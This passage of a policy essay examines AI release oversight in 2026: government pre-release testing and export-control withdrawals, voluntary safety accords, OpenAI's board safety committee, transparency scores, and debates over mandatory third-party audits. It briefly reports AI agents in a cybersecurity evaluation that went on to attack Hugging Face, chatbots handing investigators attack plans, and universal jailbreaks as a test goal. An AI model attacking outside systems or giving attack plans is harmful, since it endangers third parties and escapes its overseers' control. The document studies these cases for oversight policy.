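The US government can also test models itself. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That maximum is about 21 weekdays, slightly more than the EU Code's 20 business days. The order explicitly does not require companies to obtain a licence.

That same month, the government showed it could stop a release without one. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

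No evaluator or state attorney general has comparable power over a release. But in early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its testing framework. Without published standards, a company can't know what result would get a model blocked, and the public can't tell whether officials acted on evidence of danger or for some other reason. Export controls are also a poor fit for a product that might give an American customer bad advice about a virus, because they are meant to keep technology from foreigners.

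Two months earlier, critics had complained about the opposite problem. When the UK institute couldn't verify OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.5, Transformer argued that government testing was of limited use if testers couldn't establish whether a model was safe to release and companies didn't have to listen to them. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, accepted that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe, but objected that developers were making the final decision. The Commerce Department's action answers part of this complaint, since it took the decision away from a developer, but it doesn't answer the rest, because nobody outside the government can check the reasons.

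GAO, whose investigators got attack plans from four leading chatbots, had no power to order the companies to fix anything.

### Promises without penalties

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, and Anthropic also signed. The accord has four layers of oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also reports that these include internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny.

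Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This fairly describes who enforces the accord, but slightly understates the promise of outside audits, which would be a real change, if they happened, for a company such as xAI, which has no named outside testers for Grok 4.1.

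The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

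The words "where appropriate" let the company decide when outside testing is appropriate. A signatory that released a model without outside tests could say it had judged them unnecessary, and nobody could prove it had broken its commitment. At the White House six weeks earlier, Google and Meta had promised outside audits, so their absence from the Paris list doesn't mean they reject the idea.

### What boards do with test results

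An outside tester can only recommend delaying a release, but a company's directors can order it. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025, the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit's board can require new safeguards or halt a release.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the trial of *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He added that its requests for more information had held up a model on many other occasions, and that it had met no resistance. This is the best public evidence that oversight has delayed launches at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, points out that outsiders don't know when or why the committee stepped in. They therefore can't tell whether an outside tester's finding led to either delay.

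The coalition opposed the restructuring, so it is not neutral, but its concerns about the committee are specific. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have their own staff for overseeing the company. Kolter is the only director of the nonprofit who doesn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to add a second within a year of the restructuring but had not done so after ten months. Two new directors, who joined both boards, run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers.

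A committee like this also depends on the company's employees to tell it what they find. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents attacked Hugging Face the following month. It isn't known whether the committee had heard about the warning signs. Outside evaluators could reduce this dependence by reporting to the committee directly, as Transluce can under its agreement with OpenAI.

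Less is known about other boards. Companies could make their boards' powers easier to judge by publishing how often the board delayed a model and what kind of evidence persuaded it. It would be informative to learn that a board had delayed nothing in a year with ten releases.

### What companies choose to disclose

Where no law requires disclosure, companies vary widely in how much they reveal. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for what they publish about their models, including the data, the computing power and the models' effects once released. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other large developers in the Frontier Model Forum were in the middle.

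Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3 and o4-mini, shows how strict the scoring is. OpenAI earned only one of the first 29 points, which concern training data and computing resources, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners could block it. It earned nothing for stating that it filters data rigorously, because it gave no substantive information about how.

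A high score doesn't mean a model is safe, and many of the points have little to do with red-teaming. A developer with excellent outside testing could still lose several points by keeping its energy use secret. OpenAI did much better in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, which gave more weight to how companies manage risk. xAI did badly in both. The low scores for training data do matter to testers, because information about that data would help them decide what to look for.

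The fall in the average score shows the risk of relying on voluntary disclosure, since companies that had once disclosed more were free to stop. The 2025 scores came out before SB 53 took effect, so later editions may show whether the law reversed the decline, at least for the information it covers.

### Should outside testing be compulsory?

The strongest reason to make external testing compulsory is that the companies that most need it can now avoid it. Five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison named no outside testers for their flagship models. A requirement would also make it harder for a company to drop an evaluator after a critical report, because the company would have to find another and explain the change.

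The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would be among the companies tested, takes a more cautious view. Its report on third-party assessment says that outsiders can confirm a developer's results, try different methods and supply missing expertise, but cannot replace internal safety work. It recommends outside assessment in "appropriate contexts", with the depth depending on the model and the risk. It also warns that few organisations can do the work securely and well, that no technical standards make their results comparable, and that repeating a developer's full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power.

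These are good reasons to introduce a duty gradually, but weaker reasons to leave the decision with developers, because evaluators are unlikely to hire and train people for work that may never come. Latham & Watkins expects Illinois's rules to sharply narrow the choice of auditors at first, because accounting firms often lack AI safety expertise and AI researchers often lack audit experience. The state's 2028 start date gives both groups some time to learn.

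Capture is a more serious objection. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors may compete to be lenient. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the main flaw in the plans for verification organisations, and *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that conflict-of-interest rules won't remove the bias if developers still choose their auditors. Illinois's ban on payment by results removes the most obvious incentive, but auditors who want their contracts renewed still have a reason to be lenient.

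The Institute would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk. The version of the essay published by AI Frontiers compares this with UL, the American product-testing laboratory, which built its reputation while it answered to fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay UL themselves, and the essay argues that this works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt. With AI, much of the danger falls on people other than the buyers, such as the victims of an attack planned with a chatbot, who may never have used one.

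Insurers would have a financial reason to commission hard tests of the AI systems they cover. But they usually base prices on past losses, and there have been few losses from catastrophic AI accidents. They would also have little interest in harms that rarely lead to successful lawsuits, such as a video generator that shows women only as receptionists. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed could be a simpler remedy. If it also assigned evaluators to companies, the companies could no longer reward a friendly evaluator with more work.

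Compulsory tests can also become a formality. The Center for Democracy and Technology gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that experts agree little about which risks matter most. If a law fixed a list of prompts, developers would train their models to pass it. A better law would specify the result that testers must try to achieve, such as a universal jailbreak, and let them choose the attacks.

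The delay caused by a testing requirement depends on when the tests happen. Illinois's annual audit does not delay launches, but Anthropic released models ten times in the year to September 2026, so an annual auditor would examine most of them after customers had been using them for months. Testing before every release would catch flaws sooner but could add weeks to each launch. Lawmakers could limit the delay by requiring only light tests for small updates.

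The hardest problem may be that these laws cover such a narrow range of harms. Illinois, like California and New York, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An assistant that forwards thousands of customers' tax returns to criminals probably falls below this threshold, as does a chatbot that gives many teenagers dangerous dieting advice, because each case is a separate incident. CDT warns that outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most.

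Lawmakers can deal with some of these harms product by product. A California bill listed in Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) would require companies that run companion chatbots to check users' ages, assess the risks to children every year and submit to independent child-safety audits. Auditors would need to test the app as a child would use it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT this way, but had no legal right to an answer from OpenAI.
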